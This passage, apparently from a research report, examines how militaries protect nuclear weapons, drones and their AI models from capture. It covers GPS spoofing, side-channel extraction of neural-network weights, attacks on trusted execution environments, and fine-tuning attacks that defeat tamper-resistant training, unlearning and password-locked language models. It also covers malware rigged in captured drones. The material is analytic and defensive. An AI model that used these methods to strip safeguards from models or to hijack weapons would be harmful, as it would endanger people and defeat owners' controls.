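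### Have the locks worked?

No unauthorised nuclear detonation has ever happened, but locks can be only part of the reason, because weapons without effective locks also went unused. These included the Minuteman force until 1977 and the submarine missiles until the 1990s. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974. Bellovin reports that the army and air force of one of those countries apparently faced off over them that year.

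Code locks came closest to being tested after 1991, when Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads but Moscow kept the means of authorising their use. Ukraine had capable engineers and a couple of years to try to take control of the weapons. It agreed in 1994 to give them up, so outsiders never learned whether the engineers could have succeeded. The engineering argument for the locks is strong, but there is little historical evidence of how well they work, and there is no public case of a thief attacking a modern American lock.

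The locks also worked under very favorable conditions. The weapons were few enough to track individually, soldiers guarded them, one authority released the codes, crews had time to enter them, and almost any expense was acceptable. A cheap autonomous drone has few of these advantages.

### The same lock on a cheap drone

The most obvious difference between locks for nuclear weapons and locks for drones is price. One six-digit nuclear lock cost $50,000 in 1984, according to *Permissive Action Links*, an old copy of a web page by Bellovin. Fitting 10,000 drones at that price would cost $500 million, which is 50 times the price of the drones if each costs $1,000. The cryptography is affordable, since a chip that can check a signed permission costs a few dollars. Much of the cost of a nuclear lock probably comes from the tamper-sensing barrier and from testing, in which competing agencies try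 to break in. A drone maker would have to spend less on both.

Protection is also easier to defeat when the enemy can capture many copies of a weapon. Nuclear designers assume that a government trying to steal bombs would ruin several to get one working, so guards must prevent it from ever collecting several. An army that launches thousands of drones gives the enemy a steady supply, and enemy engineers can ruin dozens while learning how to open one. Any flaw they find will probably be present in every drone of that model, even if each has its own key.

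The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) calls for controls that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay is very useful when a weapon is guarded because it gives soldiers time to retake it. Nobody comes to recover a drone that lands behind enemy lines, so its lock has to hold for as long as the drone is useful to the enemy.

Central authorization would be a burden for drones because crews launch every day and someone must get fresh permissions to all of them, whereas a president may release nuclear codes once or never. Using a one-way function to derive codes from a master code, as with the bomb's technician, would help. A battalion could receive codes only for its own drones and only for that day, so a lost laptop would not expose the codes for the rest of the army's drones.

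Long codes need not delay a launch much. The nuclear laboratories found that soldiers could not use codes longer than twelve digits in battle, but a launch computer can load a much longer code through a cable in a second. This also works when the enemy is jamming the radio, if the permission reached the launch site beforehand.

The comparison with nuclear weapons no longer holds once a drone has taken off. Where a radio link was unreliable, the nuclear powers trusted people stationed with the weapon. A drone that flies by itself has no one on board who could refuse to authorize an attack, as Arkhipov did, so it is constrained only by the limits its owner set before launch.

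The drone's software is also harder to protect. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, note that engineers traditionally secure a computer by restricting its inputs and keeping it off networks, but autonomy requires many inputs. They add that an enemy can craft an input that reliably makes a trained model misbehave, and that nobody had found a robust defense. Designers should therefore keep the lock out of the neural network and put it in a small separate circuit between the drone's computer and its warhead.

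Such a circuit could copy the strong links by arming the warhead only after a person had entered a signal at launch and the drone's sensors had registered a normal flight. That would protect the launch crew from accidents and many software errors. It would protect less against a clever captor, since Bellovin notes that on nuclear weapons the flight signals come from outside the protective barrier, where someone could presumably fake them. The human signal would also mean less than it does on a bomb, because the person would approve an area and a type of target before the drone had found anything to attack.

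The self-disabling feature carries over better, and may even suit drones more than bombs. A bomb that disables itself by mistake has to go back to the factory. If 2 per cent of drones disable themselves by mistake, a commander who needs 1,000 can launch about 1,020. Designers can therefore make tamper sensors on drones far more sensitive than nuclear engineers would accept on a bomb, as long as the drones fail independently. A 2 per cent chance that a software fault, or an enemy who has learned how to trigger the sensors, shuts down all the drones together is far worse, because the spares would shut down too.

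Bellovin concludes from the locks that designers should find the one path that every use of a weapon must take and block it, without keeping the vital secret inside the lock. On a nuclear weapon that path runs through components that a thief would struggle to replace, but nearly everything on a cheap drone is replaceable. An engineer who finds a locked drone can replace its computer with a commercial flight controller and steer the same airframe by hand with the same explosive on board. The lock can protect only what he cannot buy elsewhere, which on an autonomous drone is mostly the software and the model weights.

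## Captured drones and what an enemy learns from them

Governments seldom reveal what an enemy learned from a captured weapon. One exception is an American spy plane that landed in China in 2001. Journalists published the classified damage review in The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). The plane had a crew and no AI, but like an autonomous drone, it carried valuable software on ordinary computers.

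### The spy plane on Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, a propeller aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. The EP-3E fell more than 14,000 feet before its pilot regained control and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. CBS News reported that China refused to let the Americans fly the plane home, so it was returned in pieces.

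The reviewers came from the armed services and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to their report, the U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP 3 Damage Assessment*, the plane landed 29 minutes after the collision and the crew got off about 26 minutes later. The reviewers concluded that the crew had time to throw everything sensitive overboard.

Only one crew member had ever taken part in an airborne destruction drill. The plane had no shredder, so an officer attacked the laptops with a blunt 16-inch fire axe. Operators smashed the screens and control panels they could reach, but the signal processors survived. Someone used the metal box of encryption keys as a hammer until it burst open and scattered the keys, which the crew had to pick up. The officer responsible for intercepted communications thought the plane was about to ditch and decided not to throw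 the secret material out, so much of it was still in a cabinet when the plane landed.

The worst losses were two portable computers. One could process 40 kinds of data signal that radars and weapons exchange with their control centres. The other held signal-analysis software, including its source code and tutorials. China returned both with shattered hard drives. When technicians repeated the crew's attempt to destroy the first computer, the drive survived, and the crew had stowed the second computer intact. The reviewers therefore believed that the Chinese had copied the drives and then broken them.

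China also got the plane's encryption machines, but this did little harm. Their designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture one, so they made secrecy depend on keys that normally changed every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced every key except a worldwide one for satellite navigation. The only plan for the eavesdropping equipment was for the crew to destroy it.

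The reviewers rated the overall damage low. They rated the damage to battlefield eavesdropping medium, meaning that recovery would take a concerted effort. These were worst-case estimates that assumed China would exploit everything it found. By July 2001 the Americans had seen no resulting change in Chinese communications, but three months was too short to tell.

The review mainly recommended protecting the information itself, through encryption and rapid overwriting of disks, instead of relying on physical destruction. That applies even more to a drone, which has nobody on board to destroy equipment by hand. The crew had also brought files they did not need, on Russia, North Korea, India and the Persian Gulf. Militaries could avoid the same problem with an autonomous drone by loading only the terrain images and target types for that day's mission, which costs nothing and limits the loss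 even if every other protection fails.

The destruction also caused problems for the crew. They cut the power to a satellite radio, which erased its stored frequencies, and destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists. They could call headquarters after landing only because one officer remembered the frequency.

### The drone that Iran copied

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone that the US Air Force operated for the CIA, and showed it on television almost intact. Iran said it had detected the drone about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. The first Western reports were that Iran had shot it down, which seems unlikely given the condition of the airframe. President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American and asked for it back.

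Iran credited its cyberwarfare unit with taking control of the drone and landing it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that Iranian forces jammed the control link so that the drone switched to autopilot and headed home. He said they then sent it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.

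Satellite navigation can be spoofed. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, and shifting a signal by one microsecond changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. An attacker can transmit copies that match the genuine signals, raise their power until the receiver follows them, and then gradually shift their timing. Encryption prevents the attacker from forging military signals, but he could still record and rebroadcast them, or jam them and hope that the receiver falls back on civilian ones. Whether the Sentinel would have fallen back on civilian signals is secret, and it probably had other instruments to check its position against. The engineer's account is possible, but the drone may instead have lost its link, come down by itself and happened to survive.

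Iran flew an aircraft based on the Sentinel in November 2014 and unveiled the armed Saeqeh in October 2016, roughly three and five years after the capture. The Saeqeh is smaller than the Sentinel and substantially different, and some versions have a piston engine. Iran had built about ten by 2019. It most clearly copied the flying-wing shape, which no coating or encryption could have hidden. In 2013 Iran also broadcast video that it said came from the captured drone. If that is true, Iran could read the Sentinel's stored data. Outsiders still cannot tell whether it learned anything useful from the sensors or the radar-absorbing skin.

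### Buying time

Armies have long copied the weapons they capture. *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) describes the gear that let German pilots in the First World War fire a machine gun through a spinning propeller. It gave Germany control of the air until a pilot got lost in bad weather and the French captured him with his aircraft. The Allies soon copied the gear and improved on it. In the 1950s the Soviet Union acquired the technology of the American AIM-9 air-to-air missile and quickly produced a clone.

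Anti-tamper engineering tries to delay an enemy who is extracting secrets from a captured drone. Huber and Scott advise programme managers to compare the delay with its price and with how long the secret will stay valuable anyway. They doubt that five years of protection is worth $10 million for a weapon that costs $50 million to develop, but ten years for a larger programme looks much better. Protecting a custom chip makes little sense if commercial chips will overtake it in three to five years.

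The same reasoning applies to a drone's targeting software, over shorter periods. Suppose enemy engineers need two months to read the software from an unprotected drone, protection adds six months, and the owner replaces the software every four months. If the enemy captures an unprotected drone on the day a new version enters service, they can exploit that version for its last two months. Protection would delay them until four months after the owner had replaced it.

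Encryption can delay a captor far longer than a coating can, because each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try. Huber and Scott quote a 1997 estimate of two seconds to break a 40-bit key, 35 hours for a 56-bit key, and ten billion billion years for a 128-bit key. These times assume the captor has to guess the key and cannot find it in the weapon.

Anti-tamper parts can also hinder their owner. Huber and Scott warn that self-destructing components complicate repairs, since a mechanic may have to open a cover rigged to explode.

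In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Anti-tamper technologies seek to keep critical military systems data* (2010), an Air Force official said that some of the Pentagon's first anti-tamper memos circulated within months of the Hainan incident. Huber and Scott quote a memo from February 1999, before the incident, so he was wrong about the order of events, but he was probably right that the loss of the aircraft gave the work momentum. The Pentagon set up a dedicated technology office in 2003.

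### What the auditors found

When GAO examined the programme in 2004, the central office had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year, while individual weapons programmes expected to spend far more. Two estimated that protection would add 10 per cent to their costs, or $31 million for one and $56 million for the other. A third expected to need $87 million to protect two technologies, half of it for testing, and thought the work might take five years.

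Some anti-tamper techniques also broke the weapons. One programme's protective coating made its system malfunction, and a national laboratory's attempted fix melted key components. The contractor eventually found a method that worked. Another programme needed a technique that its developers had promised for 2002 and then postponed to 2006. In the meantime, American personnel locked the equipment in a protected room whenever it was abroad.

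By 2008 the central office had four staff, a website and an online course, but all of GAO's 2004 recommendations were still at least partly open. GAO found that programme offices could still disagree about whether the same technology was critical. The Navy was building a shared database to prevent this, but the Missile Defense Agency could not contribute because its information was too highly classified for the database, and the Air Force was not contributing because some of its commands had not consented. One official responsible for anti-tamper work said programme managers might disregard the policy memos as too broad. The formal directive, 5200.47E, did not come until 2015.

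Later audits found some progress. GAO's *Critical Technologies* (2015) credited the Pentagon with better training and with designing protection into weapons earlier, but noted that neither GAO nor the Pentagon had evaluated the effect of these changes. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021) describes a new Pentagon list of technologies to protect. The anti-tamper office had received the 2019 version only informally, through contacts in the services. The task force in charge had not chosen a way to measure whether protection was sufficient and was considering letting programme offices assess themselves.

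The audits therefore give a fair idea of what anti-tamper protection costs, but almost no idea of how long it has delayed anyone. The Pentagon may have better, secret evidence from laboratories that try to break its protections. But an office without an agreed measure of success would struggle to use it to compare programmes.

### What Ukraine and Russia find in each other's drones

Ukraine has published much more than the Americans did, partly because it wants foreign governments to stop the supply of parts. In 2025 its military intelligence agency released its findings on the V2U, a Russian attack drone with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. The parts list is good evidence because other experts can identify the components from photographs. The agency's account of how the software navigates is more of an inference. As a party to the war, Ukraine also has an interest in showing that Western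 chips guide Russian weapons.

The evidence of autonomous targeting is weaker for a version of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. In June 2025 a Ukrainian general said that this version, which carries a Jetson processor and a thermal camera, could find and choose targets by itself. The hardware makes that possible, but investigators would need the software or a flight record to show that the drone did it in combat.

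They did have the software from the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, including its list of target types, so this case is the best supported of the three.

The defender can use such a list immediately. If the software looks for propane tanks, their owners can cover them or put up decoys. The stored terrain images show which routes the drone's operators were planning for. If the drone has no remote-control antenna, jamming crews know not to spend time on the radio link.

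The drone's unencrypted modules also helped show who was responsible for the strike. Good tamper protection would have hidden that evidence along with the military secrets. It would also hide evidence against any army that used an autonomous weapon unlawfully, and investigators would then depend on the attacker's own records.

### Drones that infect whoever examines them

Ukrainian engineers reportedly put malicious software on some drones, in addition to hiding their contents. In April 2025 a video on Russian social media warned about this software in captured drones, and Western media picked up the story. According to these reports, one type burned out the USB port of a computer connected to the drone. Another prevented Russian technicians from reprogramming the drone's chip. A third let Ukrainians take back control of a drone that Russians were reusing, or revealed its new operator's location.

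It is technically plausible for a captured drone to attack a computer connected to it or to block reprogramming. To read or reuse the drone, a technician usually connects it to a laptop by cable. A modified USB device can register as a keyboard and enter commands, and it can send a voltage that damages the port. Preventing reprogramming is easier still, because many commercial chips have a setting that permanently locks them.

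The evidence is thin, though, and comes largely from the Russian warning. A damaged battery or bad wiring in a crashed drone could also burn out a port. Ukraine has a reason to encourage the story whether or not it is true, because a Russian technician who believes it has to use an isolated computer and work more slowly. Once technicians take that precaution, however, they lose at most a cheap laptop to an infected drone.

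The trick could also backfire, since many drones crash on their own side of the front. If a Ukrainian mechanic connects one to his laptop without first disabling the malware, it ruins the laptop. An army that rigs its drones this way needs a reliable method of telling its mechanics which ones are safe, and it must keep that method secret from the enemy.

Rigging the explosive to go off when someone opens the drone would also raise a legal problem. The UN convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons has a protocol that restricts booby-traps, which it defines as devices meant to kill or injure. Software that only ruins a computer would fall outside that definition.

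### Why cheap drones carry little protection

The small attack drones that both armies launch in huge numbers cost around $500 each. One contractor in GAO's 2004 audit estimated that anti-tamper protection would cost $3,372 per unit in future production. That estimate was for a far more complicated system, and prices have changed, but the same sum would be nearly seven times the price of a small drone. It would add roughly 10 per cent to the price of a Shahed-type drone, which costs about $35,000, and the American programmes expected to pay about that share.

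Even modest protection reduces the number of drones an army can buy. A budget of $1 million pays for 2,000 drones at $500 each. If a tamper-resistant casing and chip add $100 to each drone, the same money buys 1,666, so the army gives up a sixth of its attacks. Many commanders would reject that tradeoff, especially as most attack drones explode or crash too badly to be useful to an enemy.

The hardware also contains little to protect. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) notes that the Jetson is a commercial product that Nvidia did not design for weapons. The Shahed is attractive because it is simple and cheap to build, which anyone can see from a wreck. By December 2025, the United States had reverse-engineered it and deployed a squadron of the resulting drone, LUCAS, to the Middle East.

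The cost argument is much weaker for software. An army has to buy a tamper-resistant casing for every drone, but it pays for most of the work of encrypting the software only once. If that work costs $1 million and the army builds 100,000 drones, it adds $10 to the cost of each. Jetson processors already support encrypted storage and can refuse to start altered software, but someone has to enable these features and manage the keys.

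The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone evidently did not do this for the modules that investigators read. They may have been in a hurry, or wanted crews to swap parts and load maps in the field without waiting for a key. They may also have expected the software to be out of date before Ukraine could make much use of it. That would be a reasonable bet if reading the software took months, but the investigators published their findings within weeks.

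### When AI speeds up the examiner

Anti-tamper measures delay an enemy for less time if its engineers work faster. Much of their work is translating a chip's machine code into readable form, working out what each routine does, and looking for where the program stores its passwords. Language models can do much of this, and an engineer can run them on many routines at once. How much time this saves on a captured drone is a guess, because any army that has measured it has good reason to keep the result secret.

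The effect could still be large. If AI tools made the engineers in the earlier example four times faster at every step, they would read the protected software in two months instead of eight. The owner replaces that software every four months, so the enemy would have two months to exploit it. The protected drone would be as exposed as the unprotected one was before the speedup. The engineers would read the unprotected drone's software in about two weeks.

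Some steps would not speed up nearly as much. Removing the coating from a chip without ruining it still takes equipment and spare specimens, and faster programming does not help with guessing a long encryption key. The time saved would therefore be greatest against drones whose makers rely on obscure, unencrypted software to slow an enemy down.

In the example, the owner could restore the original protection by replacing the software every two months instead of every four. He would then have to use the update channel twice as often, on every drone in the fleet, and keep the enemy out of it each time.

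## Making a captured or stolen AI model useless

Investigators could read the software of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia because its makers had left it unencrypted. To keep its neural networks from a captor, an army can encrypt the weights and keep the key out of the captor's reach. It can also try to train the network so that a captor who gets the weights anyway can't easily adapt them to other purposes. Engineers have used encryption for decades and know its weak points fairly well. Training a network to resist adaptation is much newer, and researchers have tested it almost entirely on large language models, which have little in common with the small networks that recognise targets for a drone.

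### From encrypted file to running network

A drone's neural network starts as a file of numbers, W. Before delivery, the owner encrypts the file with a key K and puts only the result, C = Encrypt(K, W), on the drone. Someone who copies the storage card gets C, which is useless without K. But the drone needs K every time it flies, so K has to be on board at least some of the time.

Designers usually encrypt K too, with another key that the chip maker burns into the processor and that no program can read. Each processor has a different key, so a captor cannot move the card to another drone of the same type and read it there. When the drone starts, a small permanent program in the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the targeting software. The chip recovers K only if all the checks succeed. If a captor alters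 the software to make it output the weights, a check fails and K stays encrypted.

The processor then decrypts the weights, W = Decrypt(K, C), inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that the drone's other programs cannot read. Many networks don't fit in the chip's memory, so the chip encrypts the data again before sending it to separate memory chips. If a sensor detects that someone is opening the casing, the chip erases the keys, which takes a tiny fraction of a second because a typical key is 32 bytes long. By contrast, the crew of the EP-3E had most of an hour to destroy their data and still left readable hard drives behind.

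Encrypted memory can still leak information. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes an attack called Membuster, in which researchers watched the memory traffic of a protected dictionary program. They could not read the data, but they could see which addresses the program used and worked out from them which English words someone had looked up.

Designers also have to decide whether K should stay stored when the drone is off. If it does, a captor can switch on an intact drone, and the chip will decrypt the weights as usual. The captor never sees K or W, but can hold photographs in front of the camera to learn which camouflage fools the network. If the crew instead loads K into temporary memory before each launch, K disappears when the battery runs out, which suits a drone that flies one way. However, this creates a new kind of false denial, because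 a computer that restarts in mid-air after a dip in power has lost K and can't decrypt the weights.

### Weights that leak from a working chip

Encryption protects the weights in storage and on their way to the processor, but the processor has to compute with the decrypted weights. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues showed in *BarraCUDA* (2023) that the electromagnetic emissions from this computation can reveal the weights. They attacked EfficientNet-B0, a common image-recognition network, running on two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which is in the same family as the V2U's processor.

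A chip's emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. The researchers recorded these emissions while the network processed inputs they knew, then looked for the weights that best explained the recordings. They recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers on the Jetson Nano after ten days of recording, and 316 from one layer on the Orin Nano after one day.

EfficientNet-B0 has about five million parameters, so even the larger set of extracted weights was roughly 0.2 per cent of the network. Each weight took about six minutes of computing. At that rate, the whole network would take one graphics processor 57 years, or a thousand of them three weeks. Extracting the network from an Orin Nano would probably take longer, because each step in the deeper layers mixes four weights and the attacker must choose among about four billion combinations instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues judged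 that a complete extraction was beyond their own resources but not beyond those of a state.

The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's structure and can keep the device running for days. An army that captures many drones could probably work out the structure, and it can buy Jetson boards to practise on. Keeping the drone running is harder if opening the case erases the keys, because the network can then no longer run, which leaves no emissions to measure. Erasing the keys therefore protects against this attack as well as ordinary copying, unless the captor can get a probe close enough without triggering the sensor.

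Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the boards, but the owner of a drone cannot do this once the drone is down in enemy territory. The researchers suggested shielding the chip, adding electrical noise, and shuffling the order of the multiplications. They warned that some of these measures slow the network down, and a drone closing on a moving target must react quickly.

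### Attacks on protected server memory

Some military AI, such as command software, runs on servers. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks on the protected memory of server processors, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both used a small device, installed by the attacker between the machine's memory and its processor, to extract secrets that the hardware was supposed to protect.

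They exploited the same weakness. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same scrambled text, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. One of Intel's consumer products avoided this by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. A proper fix requires new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for one as unrealistic.

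TEE.fail also undermined the rule that only intact hardware gets the key. A protected server proves to a remote key server that it is genuine by signing a statement with its own secret. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail extracted such a secret from Intel's system. A thief with that secret could pass off a computer he controls as a protected server and request K. The same paper reports a newer attack that extracted an AMD server processor's root secret using only software.

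TEE.fail and Battering RAM would be harder to carry out on a Jetson, because its memory chips are soldered next to the processor instead of plugged into slots. A server at headquarters has guards, so the most exposed machine is probably one in a vehicle or forward command post that the enemy overruns. Its crew would be safer erasing the keys than relying on the chip to protect them.

### Training a model to resist retraining

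A captor who gets the weights can fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training with his own examples. This takes far less computation than training a network from scratch. Tamper-resistant training is meant to remove that advantage.

Most researchers in this field want to stop people from using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to get dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. They are content to remove that knowledge for everyone. But an army wants its weapon to keep its dangerous skill, so it could use these methods only to limit what else the weapon can learn. For example, it might try to make a network that recognises tanks hard to retrain to recognise people.

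Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced an early method called TAR. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly fine-tunes the model, and the developer then adjusts the original weights θ to make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · L_attack(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

L_attack is high when the simulated attack succeeds, L_keep is high when the model loses its ordinary skills, and the two λ values set the balance. The choice of L_attack turned out to matter a great deal. With one version, the model resisted the attacker's first few steps and then gave way. With the version they adopted, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguard survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps in tests with up to 26 attacks. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples.)

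TAR did not hold up well under outside testing. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi et al. (2025) re-examined it and an earlier safeguard by Domenic Rosati and others. They concluded that durability tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

A larger comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, some with added defences, and every model was vulnerable to at least one. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also lowered the model's score on a test of general ability from 45 per cent to about 18 per cent, although part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. A targeting network that lost that much accuracy would be of little use to its owner.

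Unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model, has done no better. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), attackers have broken the best methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject. This suggests the methods hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Someone who captures a model cannot recover knowledge that never got into its weights. For *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first posted in 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology with possible uses in weapons, which made up 8 to 9 per cent of the total in the strictest version. These filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general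 tests and much worse on questions about that biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers acknowledge that this is still not much in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05 per cent of the original training text, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. The researchers think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the biology collection they used and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. Data for retraining a captured drone would be much easier to get, because armies film each other's vehicles every day.

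The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them the relevant passage. A language model that can search the web or a stolen manual could fill gaps in its knowledge the same way, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tamper-resistant defences against this as an unsolved problem.

In the later paper *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words from the training text and kept the rest of each document, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak at medicine as a model trained on unfiltered text with one 7,000th of the computation. Filtering out whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation to about one 30th.

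*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went further than document filtering by pushing the model away from medicine throughout its training. After every 50 ordinary steps, it took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, about twenty times the 0.10 million it needed with document filtering alone.

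Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the amount of text they trained the model on. Glarou and Jaggi also tested word-by-word filtering at this size, and undoing it took just 0.23 million tokens. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 is therefore a much better measure of how little medicine a model has learned when its developers release it than of how quickly someone else can teach it.

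Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the *Deep Ignorance* results in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They changed the filtered model's weights so that it gave all the same answers but was quicker to retrain. After 293 updates it got 69.3 per cent of its training questions right, against 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. Without the change, the filtered model reached 58.5 per cent. They could also slow the unfiltered model's retraining until it looked more resistant than the filtered one.

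They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own, which is somewhat stronger than their numbers support. On questions held back from the retraining, the altered filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60, with only three runs each. O'Brien and colleagues had also retrained their models on papers, so the step counts in the two studies aren't comparable. But the result shows that resistance measured in retraining steps depends partly on how the attacker prepares the weights, which a developer cannot control after release.

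### Models that need a password

A password-locked model comes closer to what an army wants, which is a skill that only its owner can use. The developer trains the model to do a task well if the input contains a password and badly otherwise. The password works like a backdoor trigger, except that the owner uses it to turn on the desired behaviour.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used such models to study whether testers can uncover abilities that a language model does not show, and found that they usually can. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations often brought back the locked skill, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Without demonstrations, rewarding the model for good answers also often worked, though less reliably.

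A captor could easily produce demonstrations for retraining a drone, since he only needs correctly labeled pictures of vehicles. The password might still stop a soldier who wants to launch the drone within the hour and has no computer to retrain it, as long as the drone doesn't store the password on board. Against an engineer, it is far weaker than encryption, because encrypted weights are unusable without the key, while a password-locked network still contains the whole skill and he can recover it by retraining.

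### Small vision networks

Tamirisa and colleagues deliberately excluded attackers who can afford a large share of the model's original training cost, because they could train their own model without the safeguard. This is reasonable for a large language model, but a few graphics cards can train a network the size of EfficientNet-B0 in days, so for a network that small the exclusion would cover almost any army.

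Tamper resistance may also be weaker in small models. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the gain over document filtering shrank from twentyfold at a billion parameters to threefold at 113 million, and a drone's vision network may be twenty times smaller than that. These were language models, so the trend may not hold for vision networks. Tamirisa and colleagues mention earlier work on tamper resistance in image classifiers, but there seem to be no public tests on networks that guide weapons.

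Filtering is also hard to apply to vision. A developer can remove papers about pathogens from training text, but a vision network learns edges, shapes and textures from almost any photograph, which it can use to recognise almost anything. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, give the example of a network trained to recognise vehicles for a self-driving car, which engineers could adapt to recognise military aircraft using a smaller set of new images.

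### When a free model does the same job

The value of locking a captured model depends on what the enemy could use instead. Suppose a drone's network recognises trucks, people and propane tanks. Free networks already recognise trucks and people, and an engineer could use some labelled photographs to train one to recognise propane tanks too. Even perfect encryption of the drone's weights would delay the enemy by perhaps a week.

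The lock would still protect the owner's secrets, such as the list of targets, how certain the network must be before it attacks, and the mistakes it makes. An enemy who can run a copy can test thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer and paint the best one on his vehicles. Feldman and colleagues point out that even this protection is incomplete if the owner started from a public model. Adapting a network to new targets changes only a small part of it, so an enemy can download the original and look for weaknesses that the military version probably shares. They recommend that armies train several different networks for the same task, so that capturing one does not expose the rest.

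A lock on a stolen model is more useful when no free model comes close to matching it, as with a network trained on years of secret recordings to pick out one type of air-defence radar at night. An enemy who copied that network would gain a skill he could not download and a way to hide his own radars from it. A lock on a large language model that helps plan operations may not stay useful for long. Hossain and colleagues note that the best open models trail the closed ones by only several months, and once a free model has caught up, the lock denies the thief little.

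For a cheap drone, encrypting the weights is therefore worth around $10 per aircraft, the cost in the earlier example, just to keep the enemy from learning the target list and the network's mistakes. Tamper-resistant training is much harder to justify, since it may make the network less accurate and the enemy can train a replacement in days.

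## Remote kill switches in exported weapons and the F-35 dispute

Encryption can stop a captor from copying a weapon's software, but many captors only want to fire the weapon. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and American equipment for three Iraqi army divisions, including Humvees, helicopters, anti-aircraft guns and M1 Abrams tanks. It then used the equipment to seize the Mosul Dam from Kurdish fighters. The United States responded with air strikes and sent the Kurds more weapons.

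Later that year Jonathan Zittrain, who directed a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, wrote *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* for Scientific American. He proposed that makers build kill switches into such equipment, specifically tanks, helicopters, jets and anti-aircraft missiles. Apple had recently added a similar feature to iPhones, and iPhone thefts had fallen sharply. Zittrain thought the world already had too many small arms for switches on new ones to make much difference.

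### Zittrain's designs and doubts

In his simplest design, a weapon with onboard electronics would have an expiry date and would work after it only if it received a coded renewal from a satellite, so no stop message would be needed. Renewals would go out routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon. The weapon would check each renewal's digital signature, as the hypothetical drone with a 24-hour permission does. Mosul fell about eight weeks before the dam did, so a 30-day permission would have run out before the attack on the dam, unless the captors had found a way around it.

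Zittrain also mentions a foreign policy analyst's idea of using satellite navigation to limit where the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, would work. Syrian rebels could fire it in Syria but nowhere else.

The Iraqi government could have held the switch itself and disabled its own lost tanks. Leaving the switch with the supplier would be more radical, because it would "turn weaponry into a service rather than a product". Zittrain expected many buyers to then go elsewhere, though some might have no seller but the United States. He also imagined a switch that the UN Security Council could trigger by vote, but conceded that China or Russia would usually veto its use.

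He saw that a switch might fail to disable a captured weapon or, worse, might disable one that its rightful crew needed, especially if an enemy hacked the switch. Tanks start without a key because soldiers lose keys in battle, and armies accept some unauthorised use as a result. He also worried that a government that trusted its switches might supply more weapons, which would leave everyone worse off if captors learned to bypass the switches.

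### What the critics said

Schneier (2014) shared the essay with readers of his computer security blog in *Kill Switches for Weapons*, and most of them disliked it. Some only mocked it, but others raised problems that a designer would have to solve.

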